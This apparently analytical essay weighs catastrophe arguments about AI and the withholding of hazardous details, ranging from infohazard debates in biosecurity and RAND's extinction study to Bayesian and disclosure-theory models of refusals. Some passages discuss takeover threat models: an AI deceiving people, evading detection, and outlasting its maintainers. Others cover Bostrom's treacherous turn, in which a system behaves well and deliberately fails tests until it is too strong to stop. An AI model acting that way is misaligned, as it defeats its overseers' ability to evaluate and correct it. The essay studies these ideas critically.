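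Critics should write down their predictions too. Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as developers found problems and fixed them. But Yudkowsky and Soares also think that people can correct weak systems, and expect correction to fail only once a system is strong enough to resist it. Both sides would therefore expect the improvement up to GPT-5, so it doesn't favor either view. The informative cases will be systems of intermediate power. Barnett and colleagues compare these to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. The Hugging Face attack may be an early case, and people already disagree about it. Ng sees a fault for engineers to fix, while Forlini calls it a tangible example of AI going rogue. Unless each side says beforehand what such an incident would show, both can interpret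 the next one to fit their existing views as well.

In a separate exchange on the EA Forum, Barnett wrote that he sees no plausible mechanism for the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth over the next century. He counts AI systems as intelligent life, so his claim is consistent with AI systems outliving humans.

### Which demands the infohazard reply answers

Ng, Cristianini and Thorstad want causal steps, while Barnett and colleagues want testable predictions. Critics also want open data. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn has questioned the evidence in papers on AI and bioterrorism. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News complained that Coxon revealed no "non-public information" about the practices that worried him. Ng wants large technology platforms to give agencies, academics and journalists access to information about their effects. Invoking information hazards is a good answer to only some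 of these demands.

| Demand | What would meet it | What a speaker could reasonably withhold as hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Causal steps | The stages, the obstacle at each and a rough probability | How to get past the hardest obstacles in an attack that people could carry out |
| Testable predictions | A statement, made in advance, of what AI systems will do and what result would count against the theory | Very little |
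| Open data | The design and results of a study, or records of a company's conduct | Transcripts, protocols and the exact tasks, but seldom the totals |

The reply is strongest on causal steps, but even there a speaker can usually give the stages and the odds. A rogue AI scenario needs even less secrecy. Scientific American published an analysis by a scientist at the research organisation RAND, whose team examined several ways AI might wipe out humanity. The team concluded that none could happen by accident, that each would be immensely challenging to carry out, and that an AI system would need four things to succeed, starting with the objective of causing extinction. Readers can dispute that list, unlike the claim "it could happen", which Ng had no way to dispute.

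Most predictions are safe to publish because one can predict what will happen without explaining how. For example, "The next generation of models will hide mistakes from their supervisors more often than this one does" is checkable and would not help anyone build a weapon. But an attacker could learn which model to try, and when, from a forecast that a particular model will soon solve a particular laboratory problem.

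A similar distinction applies to data. A transcript of a chatbot helping someone past an obstacle might be dangerous to publish, but the number of people in the study, the resources the comparison group had and how far each group got are usually harmless. Records of a company's conduct seldom pose this risk.

### What secrecy has cost biosecurity

People in biosecurity have made some of these complaints too. In a 2023 post, *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a researcher whom the commenters call Nadia argued that caution had damaged the field's ability to reason. Senior people disagree about what counts as an infohazard and can't always explain their objections safely. Nadia, whose research Open Philanthropy was funding, wrote that the funder controlled entry to the field's community-building work. It was more cautious than most, and its staff had too little time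 to explain their thinking in private conversations. So newcomers tend to defer to senior people without knowing their reasons.

One researcher quoted in the post described a "gospel" of approved ideas that took up most of junior people's attention. Acquaintances kept asking whether the researcher would work on protective equipment or on ultraviolet light, which can disinfect air, although many other defensive measures deserved a look. A commenter admitted choosing ultraviolet light partly because the subject seemed free of hazards, and avoiding work that might have done more good. People who take on sensitive projects can have trouble showing an employer what they have achieved.

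Withholding details also causes problems outside the field. One of Nadia's mentors said that policy advocates could not fully disclose the reasons for their proposals, which made others suspicious and was already causing a backlash. A commenter who organised an effective altruism group wrote that biologists and engineers in it dismissed biological risk because neither they nor the organiser could see the threat models that worried the specialists. The published estimates don't help outsiders much. Another commenter cited the philosopher Toby Ord's guess of 3% for existential risk from biology between 2021 and 2120, and a figure of around 0.1% from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, whose staff said they hadn't thought about it in detail.

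All this is testimony, much of it anonymous, from people who had already decided to complain. The evidence for a backlash is weak. When a later reader asked for examples, another commenter supplied several criticisms of the movement's biosecurity work. The reader replied that Filippa Lentzos's criticism seemed to be about how likely the feared events were, not about undisclosed details. People may also blame information hazards for secrecy that has other causes. A grantmaker at Effective Giving wrote that much of the organisation's silence came from the time it takes to publish, relations with prospective donors and public relations, and that these obstacles looked easier to overcome. Nadia wanted people to apply caution with more nuance, and said explicitly that the post was not a call for less caution.

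### Respirators for 80 million people

Nadia's main example is a proposal to stockpile powered respirators, which use a fan to push filtered air to the wearer. Supplying 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at a low price of $500 each, before storage and management. The respirators last about five years, so replacing them would cost roughly $8 billion a year. Nadia argues that to justify this spending, advocates would have to show that a pandemic could do irretrievable damage and that ordinary protective equipment would not be enough. According to Nadia, both points depend on a detailed understanding of threats that advocates prefer not to describe.

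An official could decide whether to buy respirators without knowing the steps of an attack. Suppose she values saving a life at $1 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, and ignores storage and any benefit to people other than the wearer. A $500 respirator is then worth buying if it has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving its wearer's life during the five years it lasts. To judge that, she needs to know how likely a severe pandemic is, how deadly it would be and whether people would have their respirators on in time. She could take the deadliness from Bakerlee and Alexanian's hypothetical virus, but not the probability of a pandemic, which the specialists' private threat models are supposed to support.

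One commenter thought that this difficulty seldom arises in practice. Most policymakers are not very sensitive to the scale of a disaster, so an advocate should use the least hazardous argument that works. Natural pandemics can justify most plans for responding to a catastrophe, and accidental laboratory releases can justify many plans for preventing one. Only a very small subset of policies would need an argument about engineered weapons. A researcher who had gone into protective equipment "by deference" asked whether the respirators were among them. The reply was that accident risk could probably justify developing very good equipment, and that natural threats alone could easily justify stockpiling the basic kind. Defence and national security departments might be an exception, because they deal with deliberate attacks.

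This is a good reply for masks and much else on the approved list. It is weaker for the $40 billion, since a natural pandemic might justify only a cheaper stockpile without the powered respirators. Advocates who lead with natural pandemics while privately worrying about weapons are also withholding their main reason, which the mentor said made people suspicious. They can avoid this by saying that they have further concerns and that the case doesn't depend on them.

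The reply can't help Thorstad, who was asking whether biology threatens human survival at all, because an argument from natural pandemics is meant to avoid that question. Another commenter on Nadia's post thought few people outside effective altruism would need an answer, because a catastrophe short of extinction would be reason enough to act. The same commenter doubted that a threat model detailed enough to persuade someone who did need an answer would be worth the risk of writing it down.

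## Deliberately vague scenarios and the claim that details do not matter

Other people who expect a catastrophe think a detailed threat model is unnecessary, because the exact route is unknowable or because many routes lead to the same outcome. On this view, a scenario only has to illustrate the danger, and its author may leave steps blank or make them up.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

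One argument for this view is that people can't write the plans of something cleverer than they are, just as novelists struggle to write characters far smarter than themselves. Nielsen's third persuasion paradox is that any pathway to extinction people can describe in detail does not, by definition, require superhuman intelligence. A concrete story therefore invites the reply that people could already do this without AI. Speakers can avoid that reply by leaving out the details, but then they face Ng's complaint about vagueness.

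The paradox is strongest for working instructions and much weaker for a list of stages. Anyone can describe a bank robbery as breaking into the network, moving the money and hiding the trail, but few people could do it. A person could likewise outline a plan that only a superhuman system had the skill or speed to carry out. Nielsen adds that people can predict some things about such a system, for example that it could not break the laws of physics. They can therefore describe the obstacles it would face, even if they can't say how it would get past them.

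Yudkowsky has an older argument for being confident about an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on Read the Sequences, he imagines Garry Kasparov playing chess against an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and his guess at the next move would be the same for either player, namely whatever looked best to him. Because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he can predict who will probably win, but not how.

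In a LessWrong discussion of *Belief in Intelligence*, a commenter objected that coins behave like this too. We can't predict a single toss, but we can predict that a long series will be about half heads. Such predictions depend on what we already know about the process. We know that the coin tosses are fair and independent, and we have a long record of Kasparov's games in which both players started with the same pieces. If he had to start without his queen, that record would be a much worse guide.

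There is no record of contests between a superintelligence and humanity, and the two sides would not start in equal positions, because people own the laboratories, power stations and weapons. The chess argument gives good reason to expect the more intelligent side to win from a roughly equal position, but it doesn't show how an AI system would reach that position.

### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, defines a "recipe for ruin" as a technology that is cheap and easy to make and use, and that could end humanity or perhaps kill more than 90% of people. Nielsen's question about what a bright teenager could build with $10,000 is one way of asking whether such a technology exists.

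Nielsen's best illustration comes from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-9 is an imaginary form of ice that stays solid at room temperature and turns any water it touches into more Ice-9, so one crystal could freeze the oceans. A common rebuttal is that if such a crystal were possible, it would already have formed by chance. Nielsen accepts this as a reason not to expect one by accident in the next thousand years. But he points out that even a fairly simple arrangement of molecules might never have formed by chance, so the rebuttal is little evidence against someone designing it. Something a little like Ice-9 happened about 2.4 billion years ago, when bacteria began to release oxygen, which very likely poisoned many other forms of life.

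These examples make a recipe for ruin seem less absurd, but they aren't evidence that one exists, and Nielsen himself warns that a compelling story means little on its own. He sets out four hopes:

- No such recipe exists.
- If one does exist, AI systems won't be able to develop it.
- If they can, their safeguards will stop people from learning it.
- If the safeguards fail, nobody will be both willing and able to use it.

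He has strong doubts about all four, but this kind of disaster happens only if every one of them fails. If each had a 60% chance of failing once the earlier ones had failed, all four would fail with a probability of 0.6⁴, or about 13%. So a sceptic can question each step of even an argument with no technical detail. Nielsen has a partial answer on the second. He expects AI systems to make discoveries by thought alone mainly where scientists already have very accurate theories. In medicine, AI systems would still need experiments, because nobody can deduce how the human body works from the laws of physics.

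A vague claim can also be hazardous. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. McPhee published Taylor's remarks in a book, and Nielsen reports that they led at least two people to develop plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is hard to get.

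### What three scenarios leave blank

The second part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story called "One Extinction Scenario". According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, it begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training a reasoning model called Sable. The story describes the model in specific terms. AI in Context, which retold the story in a video, notes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, and that Galvanic sets it a large collection of mathematical problems. A pandemic later comes in several waves, but the book doesn't explain how to make the pathogen.

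Yudkowsky and Soares give storytelling reasons for their choices, not safety reasons. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they say they picked the setup because it was "plausible and easy to write", and made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they wanted the expansion to be slow and easy to follow. The story could have skipped most of two chapters by having Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible.

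*Why did you pick this setup?* concedes that any guess about the exact path is likely to be wrong, and that critics could easily find implausible details in any story. Sable has many options, and the plot follows one of them arbitrarily. This is a fair defence of the mathematical problems, which another writer could replace without changing the ending, but a weaker defence of what every version of the story needs, such as a model that wants something its makers never intended and escapes their control before anyone stops it.

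*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, as AI systems speed up its own research. In one of the story's two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, which the story covers in a few sentences without naming a pathogen. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it because the heads of AI companies were predicting superintelligence while hardly anybody had described a plausible path through its arrival. They therefore give the most detail about the race between companies and governments, and the least about the step that Xing and Khlaaf ask about.

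Bakerlee and Alexanian leave the biology out of "SARS-CoV-X", the hypothetical virus they recommend for teaching, for a different reason. Their reason is that speculating about the biology would itself be an information hazard. They specify only how deadly and contagious the virus is, and that it may resist all current vaccines and spread for six months before anyone has symptoms. They apply the same rule to real weaknesses. Students may discuss the fact that some DNA suppliers don't screen their orders properly, but a list of those suppliers would be hazardous.

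Nielsen gives a scenario of his own, in which a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to design a virus. He says it isn't meant to convince anyone, and uses it to work through the objections. Yudkowsky and Soares are more ambitious with the Sable story. They want it to show how their argument could "hang together", so a reader can reasonably ask which parts of it have to be true.

### Why detail persuades and lowers the odds

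Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a 60% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%, so it probably won't happen as told, even though each step is more likely than not given the ones before it. Adding a sixth step with the same odds would lower the probability to about 4.7%.

Readers often find a detailed scenario more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked another group about an earthquake in California that would cause a flood of that size. The second group gave higher estimates, although any such flood in California is also a flood in North America. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The earthquake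 gives people a cause to picture, which makes the flood seem more likely.

A detailed story can still be worth telling even if it is very unlikely to come true exactly as written. If one of its details shows that an obstacle is weaker than readers had thought, they have good reason to take the general danger more seriously. They have no reason to do so because of a detail that only makes the scene more vivid, like the name of the company.

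People who say that details don't matter usually have many routes to catastrophe in mind. If there are ten independent routes, each with a probability of 0.078, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.078)¹⁰, or about 0.56. Completely refuting one route lowers the total only to 0.52. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares can dismiss objections to Sable's particular plan.

But the routes in takeover stories are rarely independent. If all ten begin with the same step, such as an AI system acquiring a dangerous goal, that step happens for all of them or for none. The chance of at least one success becomes 0.6 × [1 − (1 − 0.6⁴)¹⁰], or about 0.45. It falls further as the routes share more steps.

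| Opening steps that all ten routes share | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| One | 0.45 |
| Two | 0.33 |
| Three | 0.21 |
| Four | 0.13 |
| All five, which makes them a single route | 0.08 |

The figure of 0.6 is invented, but whatever figure is used, adding more routes can never raise the total probability above that of the steps they all share. If Ng is right that a leading AI system has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of adopting a goal of wiping out humanity, the risk from systems with such a goal stays below 1 in 1,000 however many ways of killing people they have.

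Saying that there are many routes to catastrophe answers someone who doubts the last step of a particular story, but not someone who doubts a step that every story contains. Yudkowsky and Soares do argue for the shared steps, especially the claim that training will give AI systems alien preferences. Barnett and colleagues are mainly targeting that claim when they call the theory unfalsifiable, and adding alternatives to Sable's plan would not resolve that dispute.

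### Diamondoid bacteria

Yudkowsky once gave a mechanism specific enough to investigate. He suggested that a hostile AI could build "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that would copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air, spread around the world and strike everybody at once. A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the idea in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023).

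The earliest use of the phrase that titotal could find was a tweet from September 2021, and Google Scholar had no matches. The nearest real research is diamondoid mechanosynthesis, an attempt to build things out of diamond-like materials by pushing atoms into place with a tiny tool. In the early 2000s, a group of scientists set out to use this method to make a "nanofactory" that could build almost anything, including copies of itself. They expected to finish three of their four stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

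Nearly all of them worked on theory. One of their papers simulated the basic operation of setting down a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The operation failed four times out of five with a germanium-based tool and every time with a silicon one, though a later paper claimed reliable success for germanium. The tools would also fuse if their tips touched. The project's only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few poor microscope images. Without good images, nobody could tell whether the atoms had landed. Moriarty's team moved to silicon, where it had more success, and the wider collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s.

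At the present rate of research, titotal does not expect such nanofactories for at least 60 years, if ever. (In 1999, Yudkowsky had guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest.) Moriarty also thought the scenario was a very long way off. Because Yudkowsky had named something specific, titotal could find out where the work had stopped and ask the person who stopped it, without anyone having to publish anything dangerous.

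As titotal admits, the finding covers only the next decade or so and assumes that AI doesn't rapidly improve itself. One commenter thought the real question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years, and guessed a 50% chance that they would produce some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only about 5% that it would be made of diamondoid. Titotal's own figure for diamondoid was between 0 and 10%, but titotal was more than 95% confident that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria is physically possible. Both found the general claim far more likely than the specific one, which fits the rule that adding details to a claim can't make it more probable.

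Their underlying disagreement was about the speed of laboratory work. According to titotal, an AI learning the board game Go can play 100,000 games a minute, but in a laboratory somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. The commenter thought that people under the AI's direction could work much faster than scientists do now, and that an automated laboratory might take less than a year or two to build. Neither had much evidence, but they had moved from "it will think of something" to a question that engineers can study.

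Even if Yudkowsky meant the bacteria only as an example, he presented them as a "lower bound" on what a superintelligence could do, and a lower bound has to be achievable. Another commenter mostly replaced the term "diamondoid" with "covalently bonded" because the old term made people worry about the lack of a known way to make the bacteria. As titotal pointed out, all living bacteria are full of covalent bonds, so the new phrase was harder to check than the old one.

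### RAND's attempt to describe extinction

Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist behind the analysis in Scientific American, started as a sceptic. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he explains that his team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They defined extinction as the death of every human, and asked whether an AI could cause it, leaving aside whether it would try.

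The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover, so an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not say whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk but did not rule them out.

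Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, but secretly producing a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases might. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report, which calls this a "potential falsification of our hypothesis" but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental. So three sceptics became less sure of their hypothesis after working through the mechanisms, and they could publish their reasons without giving anyone a usable plan.

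Their method would miss a route nobody has thought of, as Nielsen's paradox implies, because they examined three that people already worry about. They also mostly took the routes one at a time, though The Sociable quotes their warning that a capable attacker might combine several. Their more durable result may be the list of four things an AI would need on any of these routes: the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and a way to keep running once its human maintainers were dead. Evidence that an AI would lack any one of these would count against all three routes.

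The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the subject, rejected the approach. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), it accused RAND of trying to predict the mind of something much smarter than its researchers. It also argued that an AI could win without killing everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the population. An AI that took control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any method and take as long as it liked.

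If that is right, it matters much less whether a pathogen could reach every island. But a reader of the Observatory's reply still asked for a concrete example, and the answer was again that killing people is easy once you control them. That doesn't explain how an AI would take control. The Observatory suggests that it might manipulate people's beliefs through the media, or steal money and hire people to work for it, but admits that this is speculative. The Rotterdam comparison doesn't explain it either, because Germany already had an army in the Netherlands when the bombs fell. Axios reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, present systems are incapable of causing a loss of control. For later systems, somebody would have to explain how an AI without an army could get the equivalent of one while people are trying to stop it.

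## What a reader can infer from a withheld argument

Suppose somebody claims to know a specific mechanism by which AI could cause a catastrophe but won't publish it because it would help attackers. A reader can't assess the mechanism, and the refusal is evidence that it exists only if people who have a real mechanism are more likely to refuse than people who don't.

### How far a refusal should move a reader

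In an example with invented figures, a reader starts out 10% confident that a serious mechanism exists for some kind of catastrophe and asks specialists for the details. The specialists refuse 80% of the time if the mechanism exists and 60% of the time if it doesn't. The second figure is high because people also refuse when refusing is the norm in their field, when they wrongly believe they have found a mechanism, and when they have no mechanism to describe.

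In 1,000 such cases, the mechanism would exist in 100, and specialists would refuse to describe it in 80 of those. They would also refuse in 540 of the 900 cases without a mechanism. So the mechanism would exist in 80 of the 620 cases where they refuse, or about 13%. Hearing "I can't tell you, it is too dangerous" should raise the reader's confidence that the mechanism exists from 10% to about 13%.

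An independent panel could examine the details in private. If such panels confirm 90% of real mechanisms and 20% of unreal ones, they will confirm 72 of the 80 real mechanisms and 108 of the 540 unreal ones. A panel's confirmation therefore raises the reader's confidence that the mechanism is real to 72 in 180, or 40%. If the panel declines to confirm it, her confidence falls to about 2%.

| Change to the assumptions | Confidence after a refusal | Confidence after a panel also confirms |
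|---|---|---|
| No change | 13% | 40% |
| The reader starts at 1% | 1.3% | 6% |
| The reader starts at 50% | 57% | 86% |
| Specialists without a mechanism refuse 20% of the time | 31% | 67% |
| Specialists without a mechanism refuse 80% of the time | 10% | 33% |
| Specialists without a mechanism refuse 95% of the time | 9% | 30% |
| Panels confirm 5% of unreal mechanisms | 13% | 73% |
| Panels confirm 50% of unreal mechanisms | 13% | 21% |

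What a reader concludes depends heavily on the probability they start with. Two readers who start at 1% and 50% will still be far apart after seeing the same refusal and the same panel report. People have little to base that starting figure on. Nielsen thinks they often fall back on "vibe and tribe" because nobody can make a decisive argument either way about extinction from AI.

The calculation also assumes that once we know whether the mechanism exists, knowing about the refusal doesn't help us predict the panel's verdict. This could easily be false, because the panel might make the same tempting mistake as the specialists, especially if its members trained with them. If panels confirmed half of the nonexistent mechanisms that specialists had refused to describe, the final figure would be 21%, as in the last row.

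Counting refusals raises the same problem. Ten independent refusals would raise the reader's estimate from 10% to 66%, but ten refusals from people who follow the same rule about what to say in public are little more evidence than one. Biosecurity is probably closer to the second case, because newcomers tend to defer to senior people without hearing their reasons.

Anyone who counts a refusal as evidence for a mechanism must also count a willingness to talk as evidence against one. A reader who would grow more confident either way is not responding to the evidence. In the example, specialists agree to talk in 380 cases, and a mechanism exists in 20 of them, about 5%.

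### When silence suggests a weak case

A critic might go further and take the refusal as a sign that the speaker has no case. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows when that would be right, using the example of a seller whose box holds anywhere from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet, but he can't lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

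Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't falsify them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The result holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back.

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia modelled what happens when disclosure is costly. In his model, as Zhu (2015) summarises it in *Discretionary Disclosure*, a manager has information about a company's value but would help competitors by announcing it. If the manager says nothing, investors can't tell whether the news is bad, or good but not good enough to justify the cost. The higher the cost, the better the news a manager will withhold.

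Adding a labelling charge to Grossman's apple example shows the effect. Suppose every number of apples is equally likely and stating the number costs the seller the price of 10 apples. He will state it only if he has more than about 20, and a silent seller's box will hold about 10 on average. If the charge rises to the price of 30 apples, he will stay silent with anything up to 60. If it rises to 50, he will never state the number, so buyers will learn nothing from his silence.

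Grossman, Milgrom and Verrecchia were writing about markets, so applying their results to catastrophe warnings is only an illustration, and an imperfect one. Verrecchia assumes that disclosure costs the same whatever the news is, but a mechanism that works is more dangerous to publish than one that doesn't. The people with the strongest cases may therefore have the most reason to keep quiet, whereas a seller with a full box of apples has the most reason to say so. Buyers can also count the apples afterwards, but nobody can check a mechanism that stays secret, so a speaker who has no mechanism can claim that publishing it would be just as dangerous. Some speakers may not know whether they have a mechanism. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests of his own product are sometimes inconclusive. When he knows that the product is poor, he can stay silent and pass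 for a seller who doesn't know.

The illustration is most useful for separating details that are dangerous to disclose from those that aren't. If a speaker withholds even the stages, rough odds and testable predictions, which are usually safe to give, the reader can fairly assume the worst, as Grossman's buyers do when a seller is silent. If she withholds only the way past the hardest obstacle, Verrecchia's model fits better, and her silence is ambiguous. It may become less ambiguous with time because, as Zhu points out, disclosure can become less harmful. Once defenders have dealt with the danger, she can no longer cite it as a reason for silence.

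Real people seem to be less suspicious than Grossman's buyers. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports a game with 324 people. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, and another then guessed the number. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second if it was accurate. Players revealed a 4 or 5 about 95% of the time, but most of those with a 2 hid it. They earned more by hiding it because the guessers tended to overestimate hidden numbers. Over 45 rounds, guessers became suspicious enough only when players learned the true number after every round. People who hear a catastrophe warning almost never find out what lay behind a refusal, so they have little chance to learn. However, revealing the number in this game was free, so the result doesn't show that people are too trusting when secrecy has a real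 justification.

### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

So far, the reader has treated silence as weak evidence one way or the other. A more radical position is that a lack of visible danger should never reassure her. Danaher argues in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) comes close to this position, and that some religious philosophers reason the same way.

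Opponents of sceptical theism argue that some suffering serves no greater good, and that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow it. William Rowe's example is a deer that suffers unseen in a forest fire. He argues that because the suffering seems pointless, it probably is. Sceptical theists reject this inference because they think humans know too little about which goods are possible to judge from appearances, and God may have reasons beyond our understanding.

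Danaher finds the same structure in Bostrom's reply to people who would release an AI system only after it had behaved well many times in a controlled environment. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which a system with hostile goals behaves well until it is too strong to stop. The system might even fail difficult tests on purpose to hide what it can do. Danaher reads Bostrom as denying that a system that seems safe probably is safe.

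If that is right, Danaher says, a hostile system could already exist without our knowing. His examples, now dated, are Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson. He sees two ways to respond. One is to call the idea absurd, because we rightly rely on past performance when we use technology, just as we expect the sun to rise tomorrow. The other is to accept it and become far more worried than Bostrom, to the point of stopping all AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between them. He thinks people in this debate need to decide how probable an outlandish scenario must be before it deserves any weight, and he says that legitimate concerns about AI can survive his criticism.

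The word "never" is too strong. Suppose that a deceptive system would pass a test 90% of the time and a safe one 99% of the time. Passing is then weak evidence of safety, and failing is strong evidence of danger. A test provides no evidence only if deceptive systems pass exactly as often as safe ones. Bostrom himself allows that there may be a brief moment before a system realises it needs to deceive people. Someone who appeals to the treacherous turn should therefore say how often they expect a deceptive system to slip up.

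Danaher writes about the hidden intentions of AI systems, but people can defend a hidden human argument in a similar way. A critic says that every published mechanism he has examined fails, so there probably isn't a good one. The specialist answers that the good ones are secret. If the reader always accepts this answer, no number of failed mechanisms will count against the claim.

The comparison weakens at this point because at least one person understands a specialist's secret and could explain it to another, while God's reasons are supposed to be beyond everyone. A specialist who refuses every possible checker, as the people Thorstad approached did by his account, gives up this advantage. Motives also differ, since a hostile AI system would be trying to defeat the test, whereas most people who warn of a catastrophe want others to believe them and would gain from finding a safe way to prove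 their claim. If they have never looked for one, that counts against them. The comparison fits much better when the speaker says, as Soares does, that a superintelligence would use methods no human can imagine, because nobody could confirm those methods even in private.

A reader can test her consistency by imagining a company that says it has proved its AI system safe but can't publish the proof because it would show attackers how the safeguards work. The company's reason for secrecy is about as plausible as the specialist's. If she would dismiss the company's secret proof, she shouldn't accept the specialist's secret catastrophe mechanism on the same terms.

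### What could make a withheld claim credible

A speaker can earn more belief by offering something that a person without a real mechanism would find hard to produce.

A specialist's track record can help a reader judge an argument she withholds. If she has withheld details before, and later disclosure proved her right, her next refusal deserves more weight. The record has to include her mistakes and concern similar claims. Someone who has been right about flaws in laboratory security may have no special insight into human extinction.

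Statements against interest help in a more limited way. Coxon's decision to give up his Anthropic shares is good evidence that he means what he says, but sincere people can be wrong about mechanisms. A specialist would give readers more information by sometimes announcing that a feared route doesn't work, even though this makes her own field look less urgent. Readers would learn that she doesn't claim a dangerous secret every time someone asks. If the chance that she refuses to give details when she has no real mechanism fell from 60% to 20%, a refusal would raise the reader's estimate that she has one from 10% to 31%.

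Predictions recorded in advance can serve the same purpose as a warranty. Grossman also considers products, such as cars, whose quality is hard to describe or verify. Good cars break down less often, and anyone can see whether a car breaks down, so a seller can guarantee against breakdowns instead of guaranteeing quality. A specialist can't offer a warranty against extinction, because nobody would be left to claim on it. But she could predict which laboratory tasks AI systems will be able to help with by a given date, if the forecast itself is safe to publish. She should choose a prediction that people without her private knowledge would probably get wrong. She could also seal her full argument and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, so that she could later prove she hadn't altered it. This would show when she wrote the argument but not whether it was correct, and she would have to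 declare how many files she had sealed so that she couldn't open only the successful one.

In the worked example, outside confirmation changes the reader's estimate the most, and the panel's false alarm rate matters more than its detection rate. If the panel confirmed every real mechanism instead of 90%, the final estimate would rise only from 40% to 43%. Halving its false alarm rate, from 20% to 10%, would raise the estimate to 57%. A panel that wants to be believed should therefore show that it sometimes rejects mechanisms, for instance by reviewing a few plausible ones that its organisers know won't work.

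Without any of this, the reader may reasonably disbelieve a specialist who is right both about the danger and about keeping quiet. The specialist has seen the mechanism and the reader hasn't, so they should reach different conclusions. The specialist shouldn't take the reader's doubt as bad faith, nor should the reader take the refusal as an admission that there is no mechanism. A reader who gives the claim a 13% chance of being true thinks it is probably false, but still has ample reason to pay for a panel if the harm would be great enough.

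## What happened when biological details were withheld or published

Other laboratories tested the best-known withheld claim in biology once they could obtain the bacteria, without anyone convening a panel.

### Botulinum toxin H

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known. For four decades scientists knew of seven types, A to G, and the US government stockpiled antitoxins in case of an attack. In October 2013 Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth, type H, in a sample from a baby with botulism. They said no available antitoxin neutralised it. Their two papers in the Journal of Infectious Diseases left out the toxin's genetic sequence, because someone might use it to make the toxin before an antitoxin existed. The journal planned to add the sequence once there was an antitoxin, according to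 Scientific American.

The decision won praise at first. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern*, commended the journal and the scientists, and said they knew of no earlier life sciences paper that had left out data for security reasons. They also asked how responsible scientists would get the data to confirm the work, a question the journal had left open. Relman, a co-author, would later ask the New York Times not to name a pathogen.

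In practice, hardly anyone received the strain or its sequence. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, first asked Arnon for the bacteria in 2011. In May 2012 he met officials from several federal agencies. According to Leonard Smith, who worked at an army medical institute, all of them wanted the strain to test existing treatments. That September an official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) told Arnon he would "simply declare defeat" if the letters continued without result. The CDC received the strain in January 2014. Andreas Rummel, who studies the toxin in Hannover, asked for the sequence and says Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel thought even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories recognise patients poisoned by type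 H.

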